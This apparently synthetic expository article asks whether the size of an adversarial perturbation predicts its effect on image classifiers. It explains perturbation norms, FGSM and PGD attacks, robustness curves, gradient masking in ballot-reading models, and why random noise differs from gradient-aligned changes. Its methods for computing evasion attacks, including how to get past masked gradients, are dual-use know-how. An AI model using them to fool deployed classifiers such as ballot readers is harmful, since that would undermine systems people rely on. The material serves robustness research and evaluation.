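# Does the size of an adversarial perturbation predict its effect on a deep model?

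## Adversarial attacks, and how size and impact are measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the output wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to see, even when comparing the two inputs. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes these as evasion attacks, which alter only the input to a trained model, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with the training. NIST lists cases from 2004 against simple spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found effective ways to compute such changes, and one showed that deep neural networks for images were also vulnerable.

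The standard illustration of an adversarial attack uses a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and it labelled the picture "panda". They then added noise in which every value had a magnitude of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, compared with 57.7% for "panda" before, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the problem with a panda.

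A tiny change had a large effect here, which raises the question of whether the size of a change predicts the harm it does. To answer it, we have to measure both size and harm, and there are several ways to measure each.

### The size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel in a grey picture and three in a colour one. Call the list x. The change that the attacker makes, the perturbation, is a second list of the same length, written δ, and the model receives x + δ instead of x. A norm is a rule that boils δ down to a single number. Four are in common use:

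- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, however much they changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula for the size of a perturbation δ, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives ℓ1 and ℓ2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. ℓ0 counts the nonzero entries of δ, but in colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

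A hypothetical image patch has four grey pixels, each with a brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. One perturbation brightens the first pixel by 3, darkens the second by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. Another brightens all four by 2.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, −4, 0, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (+2, +2, +2, +2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Which of the two changes is larger depends on the norm. The second is larger under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the first is larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

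Most researchers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which divides every figure in the table except the pixel counts by 255 and produces values such as 8/255. The four norms also differ greatly in scale for a full-sized picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03, an ℓ2 size of about 12 and an ℓ1 size of about 4,700.

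An attack usually has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest size that δ may have in the chosen norm. Budgets for images are meant to keep the change invisible, though no norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) shows how much budgets can differ between norms for changes of similar visibility. Six US election security experts examined physical adversarial examples, and the researchers used the panel's majority votes to pick the noise levels that count as imperceptible. These levels were 16/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1, and a setting of 1 for the parameter that controls how many pixels change in ℓ0. The ℓ2 budget of 2 would be meaningless in ℓ∞, because a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale can change by at most 1.

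### How an attack finds its perturbation

Most strong attacks on image models use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. For each pixel, it shows whether brightening or darkening would push the model towards an error. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model, which researchers call the white-box setting. Without that access, attackers can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or use the gradient of a similar model.

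The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced along with the panda, takes one step. It moves every input value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one, it recomputes the gradient and, if the perturbation exceeds the budget, brings it back within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation within the budget. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist that such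 attacks cannot find.

FGSM and PGD both take the budget as given and look for the most damage within it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round. It demands an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one. With L for the loss, f for the model's answer and y for the correct label, the two problems are:

- fixed budget: make L(x + δ) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
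- minimum norm: make ‖δ‖ as small as possible, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on a network for medical scans, compares fixing a bound on the size of a perturbation with finding the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It explains that researchers often fix a bound because the exact minimum is generally hard to find in a modern network.

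A minimum-norm attack estimates the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. For a linear classifier, the margin has an exact formula, which Zhao (2026) gives for any norm in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory. Suppose a model with two inputs has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − c, which is currently 10, and its decision changes at zero. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. If both inputs can change by the same amount, 10/7, or about 1.4, is enough. If only x₁ can change, it must change by 10/3, or about 3.3. The margin therefore depends on the norm. One can also measure the distance to the boundary along a single chosen direction, where it is often longer.

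Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "gibbon".

The main defence in this research is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as two opposing optimisations, in which the attack raises the loss within the budget and training lowers the resulting loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 to attack a network trained on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% at the same budget. The perturbations were the same size in both tests, so the norm of δ alone could not have predicted both error rates.

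### From single inputs to a curve

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the goal. Conversely, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Both depend on the budget ε, and plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

A made-up example shows how the curve arises from individual margins. A model classifies five images correctly, and the smallest ℓ∞ changes that flip its answers are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 (in units of 1/255). At a budget of 2/255, the best possible attack flips three of the five answers, so the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%. Both figures are the same at 4/255. The attack flips the fourth answer at 5/255 and the fifth at 9/255.

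A single budget gives only one point on this curve, so it can mislead comparisons between models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that two models' curves can cross, so that the model that is more robust at a small budget is less robust at a large one. When they moved the ℓ2 budget away from the standard benchmark value on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defended models shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

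Minimum-norm attacks fix the effect in advance, as a wrong answer, and measure the smallest perturbation that produces it. A small perturbation is therefore a sign of a fragile model, not a weak attack. If the smallest successful change has an ℓ2 length of 0.2 on one model and 2 on another, the first model is more fragile. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that evaluations of any attack with no limit on perturbation size report the distortion it needed rather than its success rate. That rate should always be 100%, because an attacker with unlimited freedom can replace the image with a picture of something else.

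Scionis and colleagues note that every practical minimum-norm attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, because a smaller one may exist. When two attacks are run on the same model and inputs, the one that finds the smaller perturbation has searched better. A large result can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. A low success rate at a fixed perturbation budget is ambiguous in the same way. A defence called defensive distillation once appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

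### What "impact" can mean

Size at least has precise definitions, even if there are four of them. Impact is looser, partly because models now do more than pick labels. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Studies of attacks on these systems and on ordinary classifiers measure at least five different things:

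- A flipped label: the model's answer to one input changes from right to wrong.
- A change in loss or confidence, which can happen with no flip at all. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, kept the answers of four vision-language models identical while reversing which answers the models were confident in.
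- The share of inputs broken, which is the attack success rate over a whole test set.
- A chosen false description. NIST's example comes from speech recognition, where researchers altered a recording very slightly and obtained a transcript of any text they liked.
- A failed task: the robot drops the cup, or the car does not stop.

These measures need not agree. Imagine two attacks of equal size on the camera of a sorting robot, each tried on 100 objects:

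| Attack | Labels flipped | Mean confidence in the wrong labels | Objects in the wrong bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55% | 5 |
| B | 40 | 98% | 35 |

Measured by success rate, attack A is far worse than attack B because it flips more than twice as many labels. But most of its errors might be labeling a cup as a "mug", which doesn't cause a sorting failure because both go in the same bin. Attack B is worse when measured by confidence or by failed tasks.

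Measures of impact can also disagree in real experiments. In the digit experiment at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and his colleagues also attacked a shallow classifier, which misclassified 99.9% of the images with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deeper network, before its adversarial training, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. Which model the attack hurt more depends on whether rarer but more confident mistakes count as worse. They might well be worse in a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person, because nobody would check the confident mistakes.

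### Several questions in one

Whether size predicts impact is therefore several questions, which experiments answer separately and whose answers can differ without contradiction. For example, the harm from one attack may increase steadily with its budget, while at any given budget the perturbation's direction determines whether it does any harm.

1. Does the same attack do more harm as its budget grows? Here the model, the inputs and the search method stay fixed and only ε changes, which is what a robustness–perturbation curve records.
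2. Do perturbations of the same size do the same harm in different directions? The natural comparison is between random noise and a pattern computed from the gradient, with the norm held equal.
3. Does it matter which features a perturbation of a given size touches? The same number of altered pixels can fall on an animal's face or on the grass behind it.
4. What if two changes of the same size differ in meaning? One may leave the correct answer as it was and the other may alter it, as when an edit of one short word removes the "not" from an instruction. A model that ignores the first edit is right, and a model that ignores the second is wrong.
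5. Does the same error in the output lead to the same outcome in the world? A car's camera system that misses a stop sign in one frame out of thirty may still brake in time, and one that misses it in every frame will not.

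## What happens when only the size of the perturbation changes

Size predicts effect best when nothing but the budget changes. For small changes, calculus even gives a formula for the worst effect.

### The first-order rule

Let s be the lead of the correct label's score over that of its closest rival, so that the answer flips when s falls to zero. Let g be the gradient of s with respect to the input values. Close to the original input x, the score behaves almost like a straight line, and a small perturbation δ changes it by about

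g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as the budget allows, and the best way to achieve that depends on the norm:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, every input value can move by ε independently of the rest. The attacker moves each one by the full ε against the sign of its gradient entry, and the score drops by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε‖g‖₁.
- Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker has a fixed total length to spend. The drop is greatest when δ points exactly against g, and it equals ε‖g‖₂.
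- Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker spends everything on the one value with the steepest gradient. The drop is ε times the largest entry of g, ignoring signs.

Zhao states these as a single rule, that the worst change within the budget is about ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, where the norms p and q are dual if 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, by which g · δ cannot exceed ‖g‖_q times ‖δ‖ₚ for any perturbation δ, and some δ always reaches that limit. If a model has two inputs and the gradient (3, 4), a budget of 0.1 can move the score by up to 0.7 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1, and doubling the budget doubles each figure.

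A linear model obeys the rule exactly, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Suppose a score has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain image has a score of 0.8. The weights have an ℓ1 norm of 100, so an ℓ∞ change that aligns with them moves the score by 100 times its size:

| ℓ∞ size of the change | Drop in score | Score that remains | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
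| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.3 | unchanged |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | −0.2 | flipped |

As the perturbation grows, the score falls steadily, but the model's answer changes abruptly when the size just exceeds 0.008. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about two brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why invisible changes can have such large effects. The score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the effect grows with n even when the ℓ∞ size of the change stays fixed. With a million inputs and weights of the same magnitude, a change of 0.00008 would reach the boundary. They also tested a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Because this model is linear, FGSM finds the exact worst case. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original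 digits and 99% of the attacked ones at ε = 0.25.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the rule holds only near x. It still gives the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient as a useful first estimate of the margin. One of the minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues use starts from such an estimate, then shrinks its search radius after each success and widens it after each failure.

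Another version of the rule guarantees safety. If the score can never change faster than some rate L, no perturbation smaller than s/L can flip the answer in any direction. In the example with 10,000 weights, L is 100 in ℓ∞ and the safe size is 0.008, which is exactly the size at which the answer flips. The guarantee is usually much weaker for deep networks. As Zhao explains, simple bounds on L multiply together the worst-case rates of all the layers, and the result is often far too loose to be useful.

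### Why a perfect attack cannot get weaker

Every perturbation of size at most 4/255 is also of size at most 8/255. An attacker with the larger limit can therefore do anything possible with the smaller one, so the worst case is at least as bad. This means that a model's true robustness–perturbation curve never rises. The argument holds for every norm and any kind of network, and it doesn't depend on gradients or linearity.

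Because of the words "at most", the argument covers only the worst perturbation within a budget. A particular perturbation may well do less harm when it is scaled up. For example, a model might classify a picture of a cat as "cat" when the picture is moved up to 3/255 in one fixed direction, as "dog" from there to 6/255, and as "cat" again beyond that. An attack in that direction with a budget of 8/255 succeeds if it can stop at 4/255, but fails if it has to use the full budget.

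Real attacks can miss perturbations that would work, so researchers can only estimate the curve. Scionis and colleagues run several minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation that works. Each image contributes a single distance to their curve, so the estimate cannot rise as the perturbation size grows.

Researchers chose combinations from a pool of seven attack algorithms to fit within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model per image, and tested them on 30 defended models. The combinations sometimes beat AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of four attacks. Against one ImageNet model, at an ℓ2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the combinations left 16.8% after 4,000 passes, 15.7% after 8,000 and 15.5% after 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences and attacks target, AutoAttack did better at the standard budgets,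 by 0.2 percentage points on average.

More searching can only lower such a curve, so some comparisons need less computation. One CIFAR-10 model's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 passes already lay below another's after 12,000 at every size, and further attacks on the first model could not raise its curve above the second's. A model's rank can also depend heavily on the norm. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the best ℓ∞ curve ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

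### One-step attacks can overshoot

FGSM moves the full allowed distance in one step, in a direction that it computes at the starting point. If the score curves, a longer step can overshoot the region of wrong answers, as in the example of the cat.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked the image classifier Inception-v3 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Attacks that took many small steps soon reached 100% success and stayed there, while the success rate of FGSM, which takes a single step, fell at large budgets. It was 72.3% at a budget of 16. They attributed the fall largely to FGSM's assumption that the decision boundary is straight. When they tested the same images on a second network, ResNet-152, whose gradient had not been used to make them, FGSM's success rate kept growing roughly in line with the budget.

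The same thing happens with other networks. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, a paper mainly about how attacks relate to random noise, gives success rates on ImageNet photographs at two ℓ∞ budgets:

| Model | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | 20-step PGD, 4/255 | 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
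| WideResNet-101 | 87.1% | 83.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B | 64.5% | 70.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Doubling the budget made FGSM slightly weaker against the first three models, which are convolutional networks, and stronger against ViT-B, a transformer. PGD, which recomputes its gradient after each small step, did not become weaker against any of them.

Under ℓ2, FGSM's success rate rose on all four models when the budget increased from 1 to 2. On ResNet-50, it went from 80.1% to 88.3%. This fits the overshooting explanation, because these steps are much shorter. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 6, and the straight-line approximation is likely to be more accurate over a distance of 1 or 2.

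### Broken gradients in a ballot reader

Attacks with many steps can also appear to weaken as the budget grows, if the gradients they follow are wrong. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in models that classify 40-by-50-pixel images of ballot bubbles as marked or blank. The researchers attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

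They ran the attack with two different losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the model's probabilities. The alternative uses the gap between the raw scores for "marked" and "blank", before the model converts them to probabilities. The table gives robust accuracy for two networks whose training data included ambiguous marks:

| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
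|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score gap | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, ResNet-20 falsely appears to become more robust as the perturbation budget grows. At 255/255, the budget allows every possible image, including a marked bubble in place of a blank one, so any model that can read ballots at all must have zero robust accuracy.

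Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. A network turns its raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For one picture of a marked bubble, ResNet-20 produced raw scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer's 32-bit arithmetic rounded to zero.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is the list of probabilities minus the correct answer, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). The gradients of all earlier layers are multiples of this one, so they are also zero and give the attack no direction. For a similar picture with raw scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was not zero. The score gap avoids the problem because it involves no exponentials, so its gradient with respect to the raw scores is the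 same however confident the model is.

The rounding explains why the attack fails, but it doesn't explain in detail why the attack fails more often at larger budgets. A plausible reason is that a larger budget allows longer steps, which can move an image to a point where the model is so confident that the gradient disappears and the search stalls.

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, and they usually see it in models with a defence that distorts gradients, deliberately or not. The ballot models had no defence, but ordinary training on an easy task had made them confident enough to cause gradient masking.

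Accuracy also changed irregularly with perturbation size when the attacks were printed on paper. The researchers printed blank bubbles with perturbations meant to make models classify them as marked, scanned them, cleaned up the scans with a second network and classified the results. A support vector machine, the simplest of their models, classified 84.8% of the bubbles correctly with no attack, 98.4% at 4/255, 22.6% at 8/255 and none at 16/255. VGG-16 misclassified every attacked blank bubble at 16/255 when the images stayed digital, but it classified all of the printed ones correctly even at 32/255.

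A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, and the attack did not account for this. The budget in these tests therefore measures the change in the file, which may differ considerably from the change that reached the model.

### Checking for a flawed attack

Since the true curve of accuracy against budget cannot rise, a rising estimate is a warning sign. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes verifying that a larger budget strictly increases the attack's success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey for defenders, similarly concludes that an attack whose success falls as its budget grows is probably flawed. The checklist's "strictly" is slightly too strong, because an attack that already succeeds on every image cannot improve, and even the true curve can have level stretches before that point.

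An attack can pass this check and still be weak. On ViT-B, FGSM's success rises from 64.5% to 70.1%, yet PGD breaks essentially every image at both budgets. A flat curve can also go unnoticed. When Mahmood and his co-authors trained ResNet-20 on clear marks only, the cross-entropy attack left its robust accuracy at 100% for every budget up to 255/255. When the attack used the score gap instead, robust accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

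Other items on the checklist catch such cases. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input, and checking that accuracy drops at least to the level of random guessing when the distortion is high. They also suggest comparing attacks. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, and a gradient-based attack should beat both random noise and gradient-free attacks. If the order is reversed, the gradients are probably misleading. Masked gradients make the search fail without removing any of the perturbations that would work, so the evaluator should change the attack to suit the model, for example by using a different loss.

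These comparisons matter even more for curves made from minimum-norm distances, which cannot rise as the perturbation grows. Bad gradients therefore produce no visible irregularity in the curve and only make the model look more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

### When a larger budget adds nothing

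An effect saturates when a larger budget no longer increases it. The simplest cause is that the measure of the effect has reached its maximum. In Rossolini's tests, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image at 4/255, so 8/255 could not raise the success rate, although it might still have raised the model's confidence in the wrong answers.

A curve can also level off halfway. On digital images, the support vector machine in the ballot study, a linear model, had a robust accuracy of 50.0% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, 49.9% at 32/255, and zero at 64/255. Accuracy levelled off because all the blank bubbles had flipped by 4/255, while nearly all the marked ones flipped only above 32/255. Between those budgets, the attack was still pushing the marked bubbles' scores toward zero, but the success rate changes only when a score crosses zero.

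Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, observed a plateau in a measure that has no such threshold. In visual in-context learning, the user gives a model an example photograph with a coloured-in version, and the model colours a new photograph in the same way, for example by giving each person a different colour. The attack tries to merge these colours so that the people can't be told apart. It has no access to the model's gradients, so it estimates them from the pictures the model returns.

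The researchers attacked two models, SegGPT and Painter, on 200 photographs that each showed at least two people. They tested each attacked photograph with ten examples that the attack had not used. Colour distance measures how far the output colours lie from the most common one, beyond a small tolerance, and reaches 0 when they merge completely. Colour concentration rises to 1 when all the pixels share one colour.

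| ℓ∞ budget | SegGPT, distance | SegGPT, concentration | Painter, distance | Painter, concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.315 | 0.269 |
| 8/255 | 0.218 | 0.467 | 0.228 | 0.440 |
| 16/255 | 0.181 | 0.533 | 0.233 | 0.463 |
| 32/255 | 0.176 | 0.534 | 0.227 | 0.483 |

On SegGPT, raising the perturbation budget from 0 to 8/255 produces three quarters of the total fall in colour distance, and the last doubling produces only 3%. On Painter, colour distance stops improving after 8/255 but concentration continues to rise, so whether the attack has saturated depends on which of the two is measured.

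Painter's colour distance even gets slightly worse for the attacker between 8/255 and 16/255. The difference is only 0.005, while the standard deviation across photographs is about 0.13. The nesting argument does not rule out such a reversal, because it applies only to the quantity that the attack optimises. Here the attack optimised one loss with one example, and the researchers measured a different quantity with ten other examples.

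### Attack or model?

If an attack can use less than its full budget and the test measures what the attack optimises, the model cannot be the reason that the success rate falls as the budget grows. FGSM's success rate fell on the convolutional networks because the attack takes a single full-length step. In the ballot tests, the success rate fell digitally because the gradients were rounded, and on paper because the printer and scanner altered the perturbation before it reached the model.

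It is harder to tell whether a plateau comes from the attack or the model, because a true curve can also have one. A practical test is to change the attack while keeping the model and images the same. VGG-16's apparent recovery at 255/255 disappeared when the attack used a different loss, but the support vector machine's plateau was identical under both losses. That plateau therefore comes from the model and the images, not the attack. This conclusion is stronger because a gradient attack on a linear model can find the true worst case.

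The plateau on SegGPT could have either cause. Both measures stop well short of complete merging, so they could have moved further. More rounds of the same search would probably not help much. At 16/255, the colour distance fell from 0.257 after 100 rounds to 0.184 after 400, but only to 0.179 after 600. The attack itself is limited, though, because it alters only the area around the people, builds its perturbation from a coarse 64-by-64 grid and works from estimated gradients. An attack on the same photographs with full access to the model would show whether SegGPT really stops getting worse at 16/255.

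## Why random and adversarial changes of equal size differ

In the linear example with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, changing every input value by 0.01 in the worst direction lowers the score by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, about half of the changes lower the score and the rest raise it, so they almost cancel. Each one contributes plus or minus 0.0001, and the sum of 10,000 such terms has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. The random change typically moves the score a hundredth as far as the adversarial one.

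Yet the two perturbations are the same size in all four norms. Each changes 10,000 values by 0.01, so each has an ℓ0 size of 10,000, an ℓ1 size of 100, an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.01. The random one can flip the answer only if more than 9,000 of the 10,000 coins land against the score, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The score changes by the length of the gradient times the length of the perturbation times the cosine of the angle between them. An attack makes that cosine as large as it can, whereas a random direction in d dimensions has a typical cosine of only 1/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the typical cosine is 1/388, which puts the perturbation within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle to the gradient. Random noise therefore moves the image almost parallel to the decision boundary and hardly any closer to it.

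### Changes that are only partly random

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers, the gap between the sizes of random and adversarial changes needed to flip the answer grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. They also measured this gap on a linear support vector machine that tells handwritten 4s from 5s, after rescaling every image to an ℓ2 length of 1. An adversarial change of length 0.08 was enough on average to flip the answer. Random noise had to reach a length of 0.97, nearly that of the image, before 1% of directions flipped it.

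The ratio is 12, whereas √d is 28 for these 784-pixel images. It is lower because the 1% threshold depends on the few random directions that point most directly towards the boundary. One normal draw in a hundred lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 28/2.33 is about 12.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes the cases between a single random direction and a free choice of direction. The attacker is restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space but can pick the best perturbation within it. For an affine classifier, whose scores are linear functions plus constants, the best direction is the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. This part has on average m/d of the gradient's squared length, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The ℓ2 size needed to reach the decision boundary is therefore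 about √(d/m) times the margin.

For a 224-by-224 colour image, this gives:

| Dimensions the attacker controls | Size needed, in multiples of the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 |
| 37,632 (25%) | 2 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 |

If the margin is 0.2, a perturbation along one random line must have an ℓ2 length of about 78, which typically changes each value by a fifth of the full brightness range. An attacker who can use a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a length of only 2. These estimates are very reliable for subspaces of a few hundred dimensions or more. For a single line, the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because some lines are several times better aligned than others.

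### Curved boundaries

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so the result needs an extra condition. For each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The smallest of these balls, across all points and both sides of the boundary, determines the boundary's curvature. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size.

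The proof requires the radius of that smallest ball to be at least about 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. This is 500 times the distance with 1% of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 times for a single random line on the 224-by-224 image. If the condition holds, the size needed stays between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the linear estimate, again with wider limits when m is small. The boundaries must also be smooth, but the condition applies only to those between the predicted class and the nearer competing classes. Sharp corners where two of these boundaries meet do not affect the result.

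This curvature is hard to measure in a network with 150,528 inputs, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule directly. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in a random subspace and divided its size by √(d/m) times the margin. If the rule were exact, this ratio would be 1. When the subspace had 1% of the input dimensions, the ratio averaged 1.04 for two VGG networks on ImageNet, and 1.05 and 1.10 for small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, respectively. These results support the rule for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. For a single random line, the flatness condition is much stricter and the evidence is more limited. It consists of two-dimensional slices of three networks' decision boundaries, which looked nearly flat.

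### Trading budget against dimensions

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the idea to other norms and to success rates. They ran PGD against ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, but let it change only a random subset of the input values. Success turned out to depend on a single combined quantity:

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

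The second factor is √(m/d) under ℓ2, which agrees with the earlier theorem, and m/d under ℓ∞, so the required budget grows faster under ℓ∞ as m shrinks. An attacker who can change only half of the input values needs 1.4 times the ℓ2 budget or twice the ℓ∞ budget, and one who can change only 1% needs 10 times the ℓ2 budget or 100 times the ℓ∞ budget. In the example of the 10,000-weight score, if only 1,000 values can change, each must move by 0.08 instead of 0.008 to lower the score by 0.8, because a tenth as many values must produce the same drop.

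The success rate fell significantly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input values, presumably because the budgets were well above most images' margins. The formula works less well for ℓ1. Subset size matters there because a small random subset will probably leave out the one value that an ℓ1 attacker most wants to change, but the formula implies that size makes no difference. Godfrey and colleagues note that their subsets are random, while real attackers can choose which parts of the input to change.

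### Networks that have learned nothing

Daniely and Mehalel prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks have these dangerous directions even before training. In a network with random weights, a single gradient step with an ℓ2 length of the order of ‖x‖/√d flips the answer with probability at least 95%, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For a 224-by-224 colour image with a typical brightness of 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 194 and √d is about 388, so ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this figure.

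The proof makes the first-order rule rigorous by bounding three quantities. With high probability, the network's output is no larger than some constant a, its gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the slope for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

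The theorem assumes that the network sorts inputs into two classes, has a fixed number of layers, and does not widen too much from one layer to the next. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, must be smooth. This excludes ReLU, the most common choice, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too. The theorem also assumes random weights, so it does not directly cover trained classifiers. But it shows that a large gap between the effects of gradient directions and random ones can arise without a flaw in the training data or the training method.

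### How rarely noise finds an error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random sampling would reveal a nearby boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance a from the image, and draw random perturbations with lengths of up to r, uniformly from the ball of that radius. The probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

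½ · (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2)

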